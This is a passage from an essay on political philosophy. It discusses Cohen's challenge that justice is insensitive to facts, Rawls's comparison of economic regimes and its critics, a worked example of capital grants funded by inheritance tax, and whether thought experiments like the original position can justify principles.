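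Cohen had anticipated this reply and answered that "procedure is not ultimate". The original position treats people as free and equal, and he thought the idea that we should regard them this way was itself a moral principle that rests on no facts.

Ronzoni and Valentini respond by imagining three people who have to live together. One wants a hierarchy, another wants ginger-haired people to have a larger share, and the third wants equality. None of them can prove the others wrong, so they have to look for rules that each can regard as justified. Ronzoni and Valentini say it would be irrational for one of them to impose a view on the others, and their argument doesn't need the further claim that it would be morally wrong. Equality enters the argument only as a condition of justifying anything to people who might be right.

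This does not seem enough to answer Cohen. The believer in hierarchy could admit that he has no proof and, if he is strong enough, ask why he owes the others one. The obvious answer is that people are entitled to a justification for the rules they have to live under, but that looks like the kind of moral principle Cohen had in mind. Ronzoni and Valentini acknowledge that they have only sketched how a methodological principle might lead to principles of action. They are right, though, that Cohen's three premises cannot refute constructivism on their own. He also has to show that every procedure needs a moral starting point.

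Mandle objects on different grounds. He thinks people should begin from the judgements they are surest of, as in reflective equilibrium, and these judgements take ordinary facts about human life for granted. Cohen himself found it bewildering to ask what principles would suit beings who are like human adults but live for only twenty-four hours.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka replied to Mandle that explaining something is different from discovering it. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but people discovered gravity by watching things fall. Similarly, people might discover what justice is by thinking about societies they know, even if nothing about those societies makes it true. This distinction also seems a fair answer to *Rescuing Political Theory From Fact-Insensitivity*, which argues that every moral principle belongs to a web of beliefs that includes factual ones. Cohen was stricter than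 Hurka's reply requires. He accepted moving back and forth between principles and particular judgements, but according to Mandle he denied that factual beliefs should be part of the process.

### Putting the facts inside the principle

Pogge, in *Cohen to the Rescue* (2008), distinguishes facts that a principle mentions from facts that must hold for it to apply. Rawls intended his principles for societies in which goods are moderately scarce. He could add the words "where goods are moderately scarce" to the start of the difference principle, or he could leave its wording alone and say that it applies only in such societies. Pogge thinks Cohen would probably accept fundamental principles that mention facts. Cohen can do so consistently, because someone can believe a principle that begins "where goods are moderately scarce" without believing that goods are moderately scarce anywhere.

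Cohen doesn't think that facts about when a principle applies count against his view either. He says we can learn nothing about what justice is from the circumstances in which people need it or can achieve it. *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics* (Rossi 2015) discusses his related reply to David Miller. Miller pointed out that telling people to respect one another's will makes sense only if people have wills. Cohen replied that telling them to frustrate one another's will makes sense only on the same condition, so the fact cannot be a reason for either principle. Rossi thinks a fact might still be part of the reason for each of two opposed principles, once something else is added. But whatever is added then decides between the principles, so most of Cohen's point stands.

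Kofman argues that Cohen's thesis is too easy to satisfy. Rawls could say, "If people and their circumstances are as we know them, institutions should follow the two principles." He could believe this whatever people were actually like, so this principle doesn't rest on any fact. But it explains nothing, because it is only his original view with an "if" in front. In the example about promises, the more general aim of helping people with their projects does explain why promises matter.

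Kofman adds that realistic principles have many exceptions. People need not keep a promise, for instance, if they made it under threat or if keeping it would cause serious harm. Listing all the exceptions requires judging which considerations matter more in which circumstances, and a short final principle hides those judgements.

Cohen could answer by asking why each condition is in the long version of Rawls's principle. If that version allows higher pay for people who refuse to work without it, its defender should be able to say why their refusal affects what is just. The defender may cite a more general principle, such as concern for the worst off, or may have no reasons beyond the long version itself. In either case, no fact supports the final principle. This answer saves Cohen's thesis, but Kofman is right that it doesn't settle his disagreement with Rawls about whether facts about people's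 motives should affect what justice requires.

They differ most sharply over people's limits. Cohen considered the objection that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. He replied that anyone who gives up a principle for that reason still believes that people ought to do the thing if they can. He even said that if human beings were incurably greedy, their "very makeup" would be unjust, although nobody could blame them for it. Kofman thinks this is like accusing lions of injustice to zebras. Cohen could reply that greedy people, unlike lions, can understand the complaint. But if they could never act on it even under the best institutions, calling them unjust seems to add nothing to calling them greedy.

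### Estlund's defence of Rawls

Estlund applies Cohen's method to Rawls's own theory. In the earlier tax example, a government should tax income at 67% because the elasticity is 0.5 and its taxes should do the most for the least advantaged. Rawls would justify this aim by saying that the parties would choose it given the general facts. When Cohen asks why their choice matters, a follower of Rawls can answer with the further principle that institutions ought to follow the principles the parties would choose, whatever the facts turn out to be.

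That further principle does not rest on any of the facts the parties use, and Rawls's two principles follow from it as before. Estlund notes that Cohen acknowledged this. Kurtulmus (2009), in *Rawls and Cohen on Facts and Principles*, likewise argues that Rawls need not deny Cohen's thesis. So the thesis does not show that the two principles are mere rules of regulation. To show that, Cohen needs the separate claim that considerations unrelated to justice influence the parties.

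Estlund accepts that cost and stability will influence the parties, but he points out that the parties assume everyone will comply with the principles, so they aren't choosing rules for any real society. He also finds little argument for the view that cost and stability have no place in justice. Cohen called it "overwhelmingly intuitive" that practicality does not affect the content of justice. But the storm example shows that inspections would be more just only if one already accepts something like luck egalitarianism.

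Cohen also argued that distributive justice is at least partly about how people's shares compare. Since efficiency is not about that comparison, he concluded that a theory departs from justice to the extent that it gives weight to efficiency. Estlund compares this to arguing that pumpkin pie is less of a pie because a pie needs a crust and pumpkin contains none.

A better argument for Cohen is that his distinction fits how people talk about compromises. A careful homeowner can complain that the $200 rule is unfair to her, and an official can agree but explain that no fairer rule is affordable. If justice already takes account of what is affordable, it is harder to say what they agree on. Rawls could answer that a rule may be unfair in one respect and still belong to a just system. He leaves details like this one to legislators, and Estlund observes that he does the same with tax rates. Both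 Cohen's description and Rawls's seem workable.

Mandle asks Cohen what justice is about. For Rawls, it is about fair terms of cooperation among people who need one another but have different values. Cohen imagines a place where food falls from heaven and people share it equally. An extra piece lands on Jane's plot. She can't move it, so she destroys it to avoid having more than the others, and Cohen calls her "a remarkably just person". Mandle changes the story so that everyone lives in complete isolation and nobody else could ever learn of Jane's luck. He thinks that destroying the food would then be merely foolish. It would certainly be wasteful, but Cohen could agree that she should eat it and say that avoiding waste sometimes matters more than fairness.

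Estlund has reservations about Rawls because of what he calls bad facts. Suppose the parties reject an arrangement as too burdensome, but it would be burdensome only because the people living under it would be selfish or bigoted. It seems wrong for these vices to determine what justice requires. The assumption that everyone complies with the principles rules out some of these cases, but not those in which the vices violate no principle of justice, and Estlund leaves the problem open.

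Cohen's distinction seems most useful here. Lomasky and Miller both claimed that the better off would not keep to the difference principle, and Rawls's parties have to count this against the principle if it is true. Cohen can say that this noncompliance may limit which rules a society can maintain, but does not reduce what the better off owe.

### Can fact-free principles guide anyone?

Rossi grants that there may be true principles that no facts support, but doubts that they help anyone judge real institutions. He cites Edward Hall's objection that even if facts have no effect on which principles are true, they limit which ones it makes sense to affirm. Cohen's reply to this kind of complaint was that political philosophy asks "what we should think, even when what we should think makes no practical difference". But he also called justice a "governing" ideal, and Rossi asks how it can govern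 anything.

Suppose again that justice would give both groups 22, but the only available choices are 10 and 10 or 14 and 30. The first matches the ideal in being equal, while the second comes closer to it in how much the poorer group has. Someone who knows only the ideal cannot tell which choice is better overall. Cohen allowed that other values count besides equality, but he had no method for weighing them, and wrote that "discursively indefensible trade-offs are our fate". Rossi concludes that people will end up relying on their intuitions about each case, with the ultimate principle as one consideration among many. The difference principle at least gives an answer, which is 14 and 30.

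Cohen could reply that people can learn from his principle what they are giving up. Citizens who regard 14 and 30 as a compromise have more reason than those who think it perfectly just to look for ways of making high pay less necessary, perhaps by changing what people admire. The principle gives some guidance in this way, but it doesn't rank the two divisions, and a legislature has to choose one.

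### What a factual mistake would change

If Rawls is right, false social science can lead people to the wrong principles of justice. The parties might, for example, reject utilitarianism partly because they wrongly believed people cannot accept lifelong sacrifices for strangers. On Cohen's view, correcting that mistake could change which rules a society can keep, but it would not change what its members owe one another.

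Many practical mistakes have the same result under both views. If a legislature taxes too heavily because it underestimates how strongly people respond to taxes, the poorest receive less than they could have, even if justice is unaffected, as Cohen can say.

The views differ more in how they describe a change of circumstances. If inspecting houses became cheap, followers of Rawls and Cohen could both recommend replacing the $200 rule. Cohen would say that the old rule had always been less than just, while Rawls could say that it was just for as long as inspections cost too much. The difference could matter to homeowners who want an apology or compensation. Under either view, the government still has to find out what inspections cost and how owners will respond to them before it can choose a scheme.

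## Can the choice of an economic system be justified without evidence of how it behaves?

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) compared five regimes, meaning complete social systems with their political, economic and social institutions. He rejected three of them while setting aside most questions about how such regimes work in practice, although choosing a whole economic system would seem to need even more evidence than choosing a scheme for storm damage.

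| Regime | What it is | Rawls's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire capitalism | Private ownership and free markets, with a low social minimum and only formal equality of opportunity | Unjust, because it does not aim at fair opportunity or fair political influence |
| Welfare-state capitalism | Private ownership and markets, with benefits that may be generous but few limits on the concentration of capital | Unjust, because it does not aim at fair political influence or reciprocity, and does too little for fair opportunity |
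| State socialism | A single party runs the economy by a central plan, with little use of markets or democratic procedures | Unjust, because it violates the basic liberties |
| Property-owning democracy | Private ownership and markets, with capital and education spread widely | Can be just |
| Liberal socialism | Society owns the means of production, but firms compete in markets and parties compete for votes | Can be just |

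Many readers of *A Theory of Justice* took Rawls for a defender of the welfare state. He came to think the book was seriously at fault for not making clear how much a property-owning democracy differs from capitalism with generous benefits.

### The four questions

Rawls says that four questions arise about any regime:

1. **Right:** Are its institutions just?
2. **Design:** Can anyone design them so that they achieve their declared aims?
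3. **Compliance:** Will people follow the rules, given the interests that living under the regime gives them? Corruption comes under this heading.
4. **Competence:** Can people do the jobs that the regime creates?

Rawls notes that conservative critics of the welfare state, who complain of waste and corruption, mostly have the last three questions in mind. He accepts that those questions need answers, but he concentrates on the first, which asks which regimes would satisfy the two principles if they worked according to their "ideal institutional description". This describes how a regime works when it achieves its own public aims. It leaves out political sociology, the study of what makes a regime succeed or fail at those aims.

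This method depends on an assumption that Rawls considers safe, that a regime will not realise a political value unless it aims to. He admits that a regime may aim at a value and still fail to realise it. Institutions set up to equalise opportunity, for example, might create interests that defeat that purpose. He rejects the first three regimes for what they fail to aim at, and keeps the last two because they include arrangements intended to satisfy his principles. He does not try to show that those arrangements would work, which he says would take "an investigation of social theory". He leaves each society to choose between the last two in the light of its history and political traditions.

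### Spreading capital

Rawls took the term "property-owning democracy" from the economist James Meade. Under welfare-state capitalism, the market distributes income, and at the end of each period the government helps those who have fallen below a minimum. In a property-owning democracy, the government tries to give everyone productive assets, education and skills at the start. O'Neill, in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* (2009), lists the policies this involves: spreading the ownership of capital, taxing estates, inheritances and large gifts heavily, and keeping private money out of politics, for instance by funding parties publicly.

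O'Neill's best argument for this regime concerns power. Suppose a small class makes all the investment decisions. The government could tax away that class's extra income and still leave it to decide what jobs exist and who gives the orders. Benefits might make matters worse if recipients come to see themselves as passive. O'Neill finds Rawls's argument about opportunity less convincing. High inheritance taxes and excellent public schools might give equally talented children equal prospects, even if ownership of capital were very unequal within each generation.

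Rawls says that welfare-state capitalism allows such unequal ownership of productive property that a few people control the economy and much of political life. This is a good argument, but it depends on what concentrated ownership causes, not only on aims, so it draws on the political sociology that he meant to leave out.

In *Rawls and the Market Economy*, Koppelman (2022) expects that only some recipients of capital would handle it prudently, and that those people would put it into their homes and managed retirement accounts, as most people with savings do now. Professional managers would still run the companies. If he is right, O'Neill's argument supports giving workers a voice in management, as German law does, more than it supports giving them shares.

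### Market regimes that mean well

John Tomasi accepted Rawls's method and used it to defend free markets in *Free Market Fairness* (2012). He calls his view market democracy. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it treats capitalism's economic freedoms as crucial parts of liberty but requires institutions to benefit the least fortunate.

In *Rawls and Bleeding Heart Libertarianism* (2015), Maloberti sets out the first half of Tomasi's case. Rawls counts the free choice of an occupation as a basic liberty because people's work is so much a part of who they are. Tomasi answers that people also define themselves by where they work, on what terms and for how many hours, so they need the freedom to decide these things too. Rawls protects personal property partly because it gives people security and independence, and Tomasi thinks savings in stocks and bonds do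 the same.

Tomasi can then describe a nearly laissez-faire economy whose public aim is to benefit the poor through growth, charity and perhaps some social insurance. He may assume that this economy achieves its aim if Rawls may assume the same of the regimes he favours.

*Is the Free Market Fair?*, a 2014 reply in *Critical Review*, objects that market democracy leaves out or heavily revises two of Rawls's requirements, fair equality of opportunity and the fair value of the political liberties, so Tomasi's regime passes an easier test than the one Rawls set. This is a fair point against Tomasi, but it doesn't fix the problem with the method, because a laissez-faire constitution could state both of the missing aims and rely on philanthropists to pay for the schools.

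Maloberti objects that Tomasi's concern for the poor carries little weight once economic liberties take priority over other principles, because the poor will then do well only if free markets happen to serve them. He also thinks that identifying just institutions purely through ideal theory has very narrow relevance, even for defenders of laissez-faire.

Jason Brennan goes further in *Tomasi Part III* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2013). He reads Rawls as assuming that people are as just as human beings can be, that everyone is competent, and that institutions achieve their announced aims. Almost any regime is just under those conditions. Brennan imagines a planned economy with elections every five years, in which the planners ask a citizen to become a farmer. She is free to refuse, but she agrees because she wants to do what justice requires. In a capitalist version, rich people notice that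 the poor lack capital and give them some.

Brennan also accuses Rawls of applying his own assumptions inconsistently. Rawls limits large fortunes because their owners might capture politics, but rich people with a nearly perfect sense of justice would not do that. Rawls also cites economists who assume that citizens are mostly selfish when he explains why people need a government, but sets aside the same economists' worries about corruption when he describes how a property-owning democracy would work.

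Rawls defined state socialism as having only one party, so the planned economy does not refute his verdict on that regime. It shows that the verdict follows from the definition and does not cover planning in a democracy. The charge that he broke his own rules does seem right about large fortunes. He could have said only that welfare-state capitalism has no arrangements for protecting equal political influence, but he also predicted what would happen without them.

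Rawls excludes regimes that could not possibly work. Brennan gives the example, borrowed from Estlund and Tomasi, of "Chicken Bonedom", a regime whose only institution for achieving justice is burying chicken bones behind the capitol building. Nobody needs a study to reject this, because everyone knows that buried bones don't affect wages, but that is still knowledge of cause and effect. If Rawls relies on some knowledge of this kind, he needs a reason to leave out what economists know about central planning or taxes on capital.

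### Can a welfare state be just?

Jeppe von Platz thinks that Rawls's case against welfare-state capitalism fails. His 2020 article, summarised on PhilPeople's page *Jeppe von Platz*, defends that system using a social democratic ideal of equality. On his account, reciprocity requires that everyone gain from cooperation, that free and equal people could accept the terms whatever their bargaining power, and that nobody gain at others' expense. He argues that the difference principle is only one way to meet these requirements. With a guaranteed minimum in place, citizens might also choose equal shares, pay in proportion to contribution, or the highest expected utility. They would choose through elections and through bargaining between workers and owners. The government would guarantee everyone a job so that workers could bargain as equals.

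Rawls left some room for principles other than the difference principle, since he wrote that his two favoured regimes would regulate inequality by a principle of mutuality, "if not by the difference principle". Expected utility looks like the weakest item on von Platz's list, because adding a minimum makes it hard to distinguish from restricted utility. Rawls rejected restricted utility because it lets the better off gain at the expense of the worst off.

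The job guarantee makes workers the equals of their employers only if the guaranteed jobs are good enough for workers to leave their current jobs for them, and the economy can sustain them. So von Platz gives good reasons to think that a welfare state can have the right aims, but like Rawls, he still faces the question of design.

Koppelman thinks it is a mistake to ask about the aims of a market economy. Prices and incomes result from millions of transactions between people who share no purpose. Welfare benefits result from continual struggle among people who want equality, people who want to keep the poor quiet, people who want more money for themselves, and many others. He would judge the system by its effects. He accepts the difference principle but argues that Rawls got the facts about capitalism wrong.

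His main evidence comes from Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland, where he says the poorest people are better off than their counterparts in any society in history. Incomes in these countries are fairly equal but wealth is not, and Norway and Sweden have more billionaires per head than the United States. In *Property-Owning Democracy*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of a collection of essays on the subject, Paul Weithman reports that O'Neill has also come to think that some existing welfare states have protected political equality and opportunity well.

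The Nordic record is strong evidence that a democracy can look after its poor even when wealth is concentrated. It cannot show that the poor would be worse off in a property-owning democracy because, as Koppelman himself says, none has ever existed.

Some of his other evidence is weaker. To show that inheritance matters less than Rawls thought, he points out that by 2014 only 69 of the people on *Forbes* magazine's 1982 list of the 400 richest Americans, or their descendants, were still on it. But fair equality of opportunity is about whether a cleaner's child has the same prospects as a doctor's child with the same talent, and high turnover among the richest Americans doesn't measure that.

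### Behaviour, mistakes and distance

The economist Amartya Sen objects in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that Rawls chooses institutions on the assumption that people will behave as those institutions require. The same institutions produce different results when people behave differently, so Sen thinks we should judge institutions together with the behaviour they produce, by the lives people end up leading. For instance, liberal socialism lets workers elect their managers. Under the same constitution, workers might elect the most capable candidates or those who promise an easy life and let the machinery wear out.

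Rawls can partly agree. His third question is how people will behave given the interests that the regime creates, and he thought that just institutions would make people more just. But whether they do, and by how much, is an empirical question that he set aside when he compared the regimes.

Sen also doubts that anyone needs a description of the perfectly just society. Someone choosing between a Picasso and a Dalí is not helped by knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the ideal picture. Similarly, a country choosing between a higher income floor and better schools has to compare those two policies, and a verdict on five ideal types may not show which is better.

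The political economist Mark Pennington argues in *Bounded rationality, exit and social justice* (Institute of Economic Affairs) that the parties behind the veil of ignorance also know, as a general fact, that human reason is limited and everyone makes mistakes. They should therefore expect to be wrong about how to help the worst off. It may be better to give poor people cash or services, with or without conditions, and a rich person might help most by donating money or by starting a business and hiring people. No government can know all this in advance. Pennington concludes that the parties would not commit to one distributive rule and would want a society where people can try different arrangements and leave the ones that fail.

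Rawls assumed a closed society that people enter by birth and leave by death, partly so that nobody could demand better terms by threatening to leave. Pennington finds this odd, since anyone who feared that an enemy would choose their place in society would want a way out. He thinks that even parties who chose the difference principle would have to let individuals and voluntary associations decide how much to give and to whom. He accepts that the resulting distribution might look no different from that of a society that had never adopted the principle.

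The point about mistakes is sound, but it doesn't fully support Pennington's conclusion. Suppose ten well-off people each pay 20 into a fund that gives ten poor people 20 each. If five of the payers leave, either the poor get 10 each or the remaining payers must pay 40 each. The right to leave protects people from bad schemes, but it also lets the well off leave good ones, which is what worried Rawls.

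A government can also gather evidence while keeping the tax compulsory, by comparing districts that pay cash with districts that provide services. Rawls thought citizens must be able to check whether their institutions are just, and they cannot do so if nobody can tell a society that follows the difference principle from one that ignores it.

Gerald Gaus objects in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that people know most about societies that resemble their own, and predict less accurately as the society they imagine becomes less familiar. Social institutions also interact, so changing one alters the effects of the others. Errors can build up quickly. If we have a 90% chance of being right about each change, and our mistakes are independent, the chance of being right about all of them is 59% for five changes and 35% for ten. Gaus thinks reformers pursuing an ideal very unlike their own society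 may have to pass up improvements they understand better than the ideal.

How much the lack of evidence counts against Rawls depends on the regime. Koppelman quotes Gaus as saying that no political order with deep respect for personal freedom has ever lacked "a market order with widespread private ownership in the means of production". That is a reason to worry about liberal socialism, but a property-owning democracy is meant to provide widespread private ownership. The policies it would use, such as inheritance taxes, public schools and publicly funded elections, are also familiar. A society could introduce them one at a time and see what happened, but it is uncertain what would follow if a country pushed all of them much further than any has so far.

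### What Rawls's defenders can say

Weithman answers several of these objections in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He points out that Rawls never says either of his favoured regimes would be enough for justice, only that one or the other seems necessary. Practical problems that might make both fail are for economists to study.

This reply answers the charge that Rawls promises too much, but the claim of necessity still depends on his assumption that no regime becomes just by accident. Weithman considers a welfare state whose poorest citizens happen to be better off than they would be under any other system. It would satisfy the difference principle without aiming to.

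Samuel Freeman, a leading interpreter of Rawls, answers that the workers would do even better if they also controlled their firms, provided the firms remained as productive. According to Weithman, Rawls was reluctant to claim that workers have such an interest in control. Koppelman quotes the philosopher Kevin Vallier, who calls the psychology behind such arguments "highly speculative".

Weithman suggests another answer, that citizens learn how to regard one another from the publicly known aims of their institutions. If a society does not aim at reciprocity, its members will not come to see one another as equals, however well the poorest live. He calls such a society only "fortuitously just". This may be true, but it is a claim about how people respond to official aims. Researchers could test it by comparing attitudes to the poor in countries that present benefits as a right and in countries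 that present them as help for the unlucky.

A more convincing reply is that Rawls described these regimes mainly to test his principles. Reflective equilibrium requires us to see what principles would mean in practice, and we might find, as Rawls says, that we cannot live with the result. This test requires only that institutions satisfying the two principles look acceptable. O'Neill thinks a just economy would have to combine features of a property-owning democracy with some from the welfare state, and Weithman expects that Rawls would have welcomed this change. But on this reading Rawls has rejected only a type of regime, and has no objection to a real welfare state that taxes inheritance heavily, funds its political parties publicly and runs excellent schools.

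Rawlsians also say that an ideal is useful as a target, because a country that wants capital to be widely spread knows which way to move even if it can't tell how far it will get. This is true up to a point, but a partial move towards an ideal can do harm. A property-owning democracy would need fewer welfare payments than present societies do. A country that cut those payments before spreading any capital would look a little more like the ideal but make its poorest citizens worse off.

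The last reply is that legislators consider the facts later in the four-stage sequence, when they know their own society's circumstances. Rawls uses this reply for the choice between property-owning democracy and liberal socialism, where it works well. He could have used it for welfare-state capitalism too, but he excluded that regime before legislators had looked at any evidence.

Excluding a regime so early is reasonable when its rules are themselves unjust. Anyone can see from a one-party constitution that it denies people equal political liberty. But fair opportunity, fair political influence and the difference principle are largely about results, and we can learn from a constitution only what a society intends to do about them, not whether it succeeds.

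### A capital grant

O'Neill mentions a policy simple enough to examine with all four questions. Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed giving every young adult a single grant of $80,000, which O'Neill describes as funded by heavy taxes on inheritance.

As described, the plan looks just because everyone starts adult life with some capital, whatever their parents own, and the money comes from fortunes that the heirs did nothing to earn. We need no evidence to judge that much. But the difference principle also requires us to ask whether the poorest would do better if the government spent the same money on schools or an income floor. That is a question about effects, so it requires evidence unless the description of the policy includes the answer.

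The first design question is whether the tax would raise enough to pay for the grants. Suppose that 100,000 people come of age each year, so that the grants cost $8 billion, and that people would leave $20 billion a year if there were no tax. Suppose also, as in the earlier tax example, that the amount they leave shrinks as the tax rises, to 20 × (1 − *t*)^*e* billion dollars at a tax rate of *t*.

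| Response of bequests to the tax (*e*) | Tax rate that pays for $80,000 each | Largest possible grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $200,000 |
| 0.25 | 47% | $107,000 |
| 0.5 | None | $77,000 |
| 1 | None | $50,000 |

The plan is easy to pay for if people respond weakly, but no rate of inheritance tax will pay for it if *e* is 0.5 or more.

The grants also have to keep capital widely spread. Someone who invests $80,000 at 21 and earns 3% a year above inflation will have about $261,000 at 61, while someone who spends it on rent and a car may have nothing. O'Neill says the grants alone could still leave capital highly concentrated later in life, so they would not amount to a property-owning democracy.

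Compliance matters because rich parents may hide assets, move them abroad, or pay for campaigns to repeal the tax. Rawls can rule this out by assuming that citizens are just. But that assumption doesn't rule out the whole response in the table, because some people will react to the tax by working less, or by spending more and saving less, neither of which is unjust. So even a society of perfectly just people would have to find out how large *e* is to know whether the plan would work.

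There are similar questions about competence. Some 21-year-olds would manage $80,000 well, and others would lose it to someone who promised to double it. Tax officials would have to value family firms and paintings that nobody has sold for decades.

A government could give the grant to a random sample of young people and compare them with others ten years later. This would show how people handle the money, but not what happens to house prices when everyone has an extra $80,000, or how people save when they expect the tax to last. To learn that, the government would have to introduce the policy, probably with a small grant at first, and raise the amount if the results were good.

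## What can a thought experiment of this kind justify?

A small trial of capital grants would give a government new information. The original position can't do that, because people who enter it bring only what they already believe about society and morality. However, physicists seem to have learned a good deal about the world from thought experiments, so perhaps political philosophers can too.

### Galileo's falling bodies

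Aristotle thought that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined tying a musket ball to a cannon ball. Together they weigh more than the cannon ball alone, so on Aristotle's view they should fall faster than it does. But on the same view the musket ball falls more slowly than the cannon ball, so it should hold the cannon ball back and make the pair fall more slowly than the cannon ball alone. The pair can't do both. Galileo concluded, without needing an experiment, that all bodies fall at the same rate.

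The philosopher James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, argues that a few thought experiments like this one let people perceive a law of nature directly, with the mind's eye, much as the logician Kurt Gödel believed that mathematicians perceive facts about sets. Brown thinks the new knowledge did not come from the senses, because nobody made a new observation between Aristotle's theory and Galileo's. He thinks it did not come from logic alone either. Bodies might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour, and Galileo's reasoning would not refute that theory, because tying two red things together doesn't make a redder one. Brown accepts that the mind's eye makes mistakes, as ordinary eyes do.

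Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, holds that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in a picturesque form. Whatever people learn from them comes from the premises, including unstated ones, and the reasoning only draws out what those premises imply. Norton's main evidence is the way people find errors. Suppose someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot that it fits exactly, and then sends it gliding back towards the slot at an angle and at enormous speed. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink in the direction of travel. For an observer moving with the plate, the rod is shorter than the slot and slips through. For an observer moving with the rod, the slot is shorter, so it seems the rod can't get through. Writing the reasoning out as an argument shows that this apparent contradiction in relativity comes from a false assumption, that the rod and the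 slot are parallel for both observers. Once the assumption is corrected, the rod passes through for both.

Brown replies that even if Norton can rewrite every thought experiment as an argument, people may not reach their conclusions that way. We judge which of two people is bigger by looking at them, even if counting their molecules would always give the same answer. Brown may well be right about how people think, but Norton's account seems more useful for justification, because two people who claim to see different things with the mind's eye can settle the matter only by examining what each assumed.

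Galileo's thought experiment also shows the danger of unstated assumptions. Brown mentions that a cannon ball dropped from a tower lands before a musket ball. All bodies fall at the same rate only in a vacuum, and nobody can tell how much the air matters by imagining two balls tied together.

The original position looks much more like Norton's arguments than Brown's perceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls called it a thought experiment for "public- and self-clarification". People clarify what they think by setting out their premises and seeing what follows, which also fits Edward's reading of the veil as a ban on certain premises. Hardly anyone would claim to see directly how many hours surgeons will work if the government taxes them at 67%, though someone might claim to see directly that slavery is unjust.

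### Agreements that nobody made

Rawls describes the parties as making an agreement, which suggests that we should follow his principles because we would have agreed to them. In his 1973 essay *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

Ronald Dworkin gives the example of a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. You want to throw the hand in, but I refuse because I am about to win. You can say that I would have agreed to throw it in if somebody had raised the question before we started. But this only draws attention to the fairness of your solution. I never actually agreed to it, so if I can show that it is unfair, my hypothetical agreement gives you no other reason to hold me to it.

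Dworkin's other example is about ignorance. Suppose that on Monday I don't know what my painting is worth and would sell it to you for $100. On Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have accepted that price on Monday. A talented person could object to the difference principle in the same way. In the earlier example, she would get 60 under the rules that give the two groups 13 and 60. She might have preferred the rules that give them 14 and 30 when she was behind the veil, but only because she did not know how well she would do.

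Rawls's followers can answer that she has no right to use information about her talents, unlike information about the painting's value. The veil would then only prevent unfair bargaining. Dworkin thinks this leads to a dilemma. If rules that favour the talented are obviously unfair, we can reject them for that reason without asking what anyone would choose. If they are not obviously unfair, the veil does more than prevent unfair bargaining, because it changes what is in people's interest to choose. We then still need a reason to care about a choice made under those conditions.

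According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls meant the original position to reveal the implications of convictions people already have, not to create new obligations. If the conditions of the choice express those convictions correctly, people are committed to the resulting principles even if they would not now agree to them.

This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the agreement binds anyone. Rawls still needs an agreement within the thought experiment for his argument from the strains of commitment. That argument affects which principles the parties choose, but our reason to follow those principles has to come from the convictions behind the set-up.

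### What the veil adds to our convictions

If the two principles already fit our convictions, it is not obvious why we need the original position as well. Dworkin raised this question and answered that the original position is a halfway point in a deeper theory, and that this theory explains why the position's conditions are the right ones.

He also distinguished two models of moral convictions, which resemble the two accounts of thought experiments. On the natural model, a conviction is like an observation of a moral reality, so someone who can't reconcile two convictions should keep both and hope for a better theory, as an astronomer keeps puzzling observations. On the constructive model, people in power must act on principles that they can state publicly and apply consistently, so an official who can't reconcile two convictions must give one up.

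Dworkin argued that reflective equilibrium makes sense only on the constructive model, because the method lets us drop a firm conviction to make a theory fit better. If our convictions were evidence of independent moral facts, this would be like a naturalist erasing footprints that didn't match his idea of the animal. The results therefore depend on the convictions people start with and the theories they compare. Dworkin notes that Rawls had no doubt a longer list of theories would contain something better than his two principles.

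The economist Bryan Caplan is much more critical of the veil, which he called a "massive philosophical make-work project" in a 2014 post on Econlib. He argues that choices based on ignorance deserve special respect only if the facts we ignore are morally objectionable. But people have to decide which facts those are before they can use the veil. Egalitarians object to inequality and libertarians object to forced equality, so the veil won't bring them to agree. Caplan grants that the veil counts against slavery, but so does almost every other moral theory.

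In the comments, one reader pointed out that the veil hides only facts about oneself, while Caplan had written as if the choosers were ignorant of obvious facts in general. Another compared the veil to the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. The child who cuts doesn't know which piece she will get, so she has a reason to cut fairly, and the rule works even if the children have no theory of justice. A third thought that the veil would narrow disagreement without ending it. Caplan had also remarked that actual agreements have moral force and hypothetical ones have none. A reader replied that we still need to explain why people should keep actual agreements, and that one explanation is that everyone would want agreements to be enforceable, whatever their own position turned out to be.

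The cake rule works partly because the size of the cake is fixed and both children want the same thing. A society's output, by contrast, depends on how people expect to divide it. The comparison is still a partial answer to Caplan's objection, because people who agree that nobody should favour themselves may not know what that requires, and the veil can help them work it out. Caplan is right that the veil is of little use to someone who rejects its moral assumptions, as most libertarians do. Another reader of his post asked who the parties might turn out to be, since they might be born in another country or century, or as members of another species. Rawls answers such questions before the parties start to reason, and his answers greatly affect what they choose.

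An argument can also change people's minds without giving them any new facts. Norton cites Russell's paradox, which used only accepted ideas about sets and forced mathematicians to give those ideas up. He adds that an argument of this kind doesn't determine which assumption to drop. Suppose someone believes that nobody deserves a better life because of the family or the body they were born with, and also that a gifted surgeon deserves everything the market will pay. The original position can likewise show that these beliefs are hard to combine, but not which one to abandon.

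### The ideal gas

Scientists often learn from models that they know to be inaccurate, and some people read the original position as a model of this sort. Rawls's assumptions of full compliance and a closed society resemble the simplifications that physicists make when they use the ideal gas law:

*PV* = *nRT*

The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount *n* of gas, where *R* is a constant. The law would be exact if molecules took up no space and did not attract one another. Rosenberg (2016) argues that Rawls's derivation of his principles lacks the features that make the law a good example of ideal theory. He concludes that political philosophy has little scope for ideal theory.

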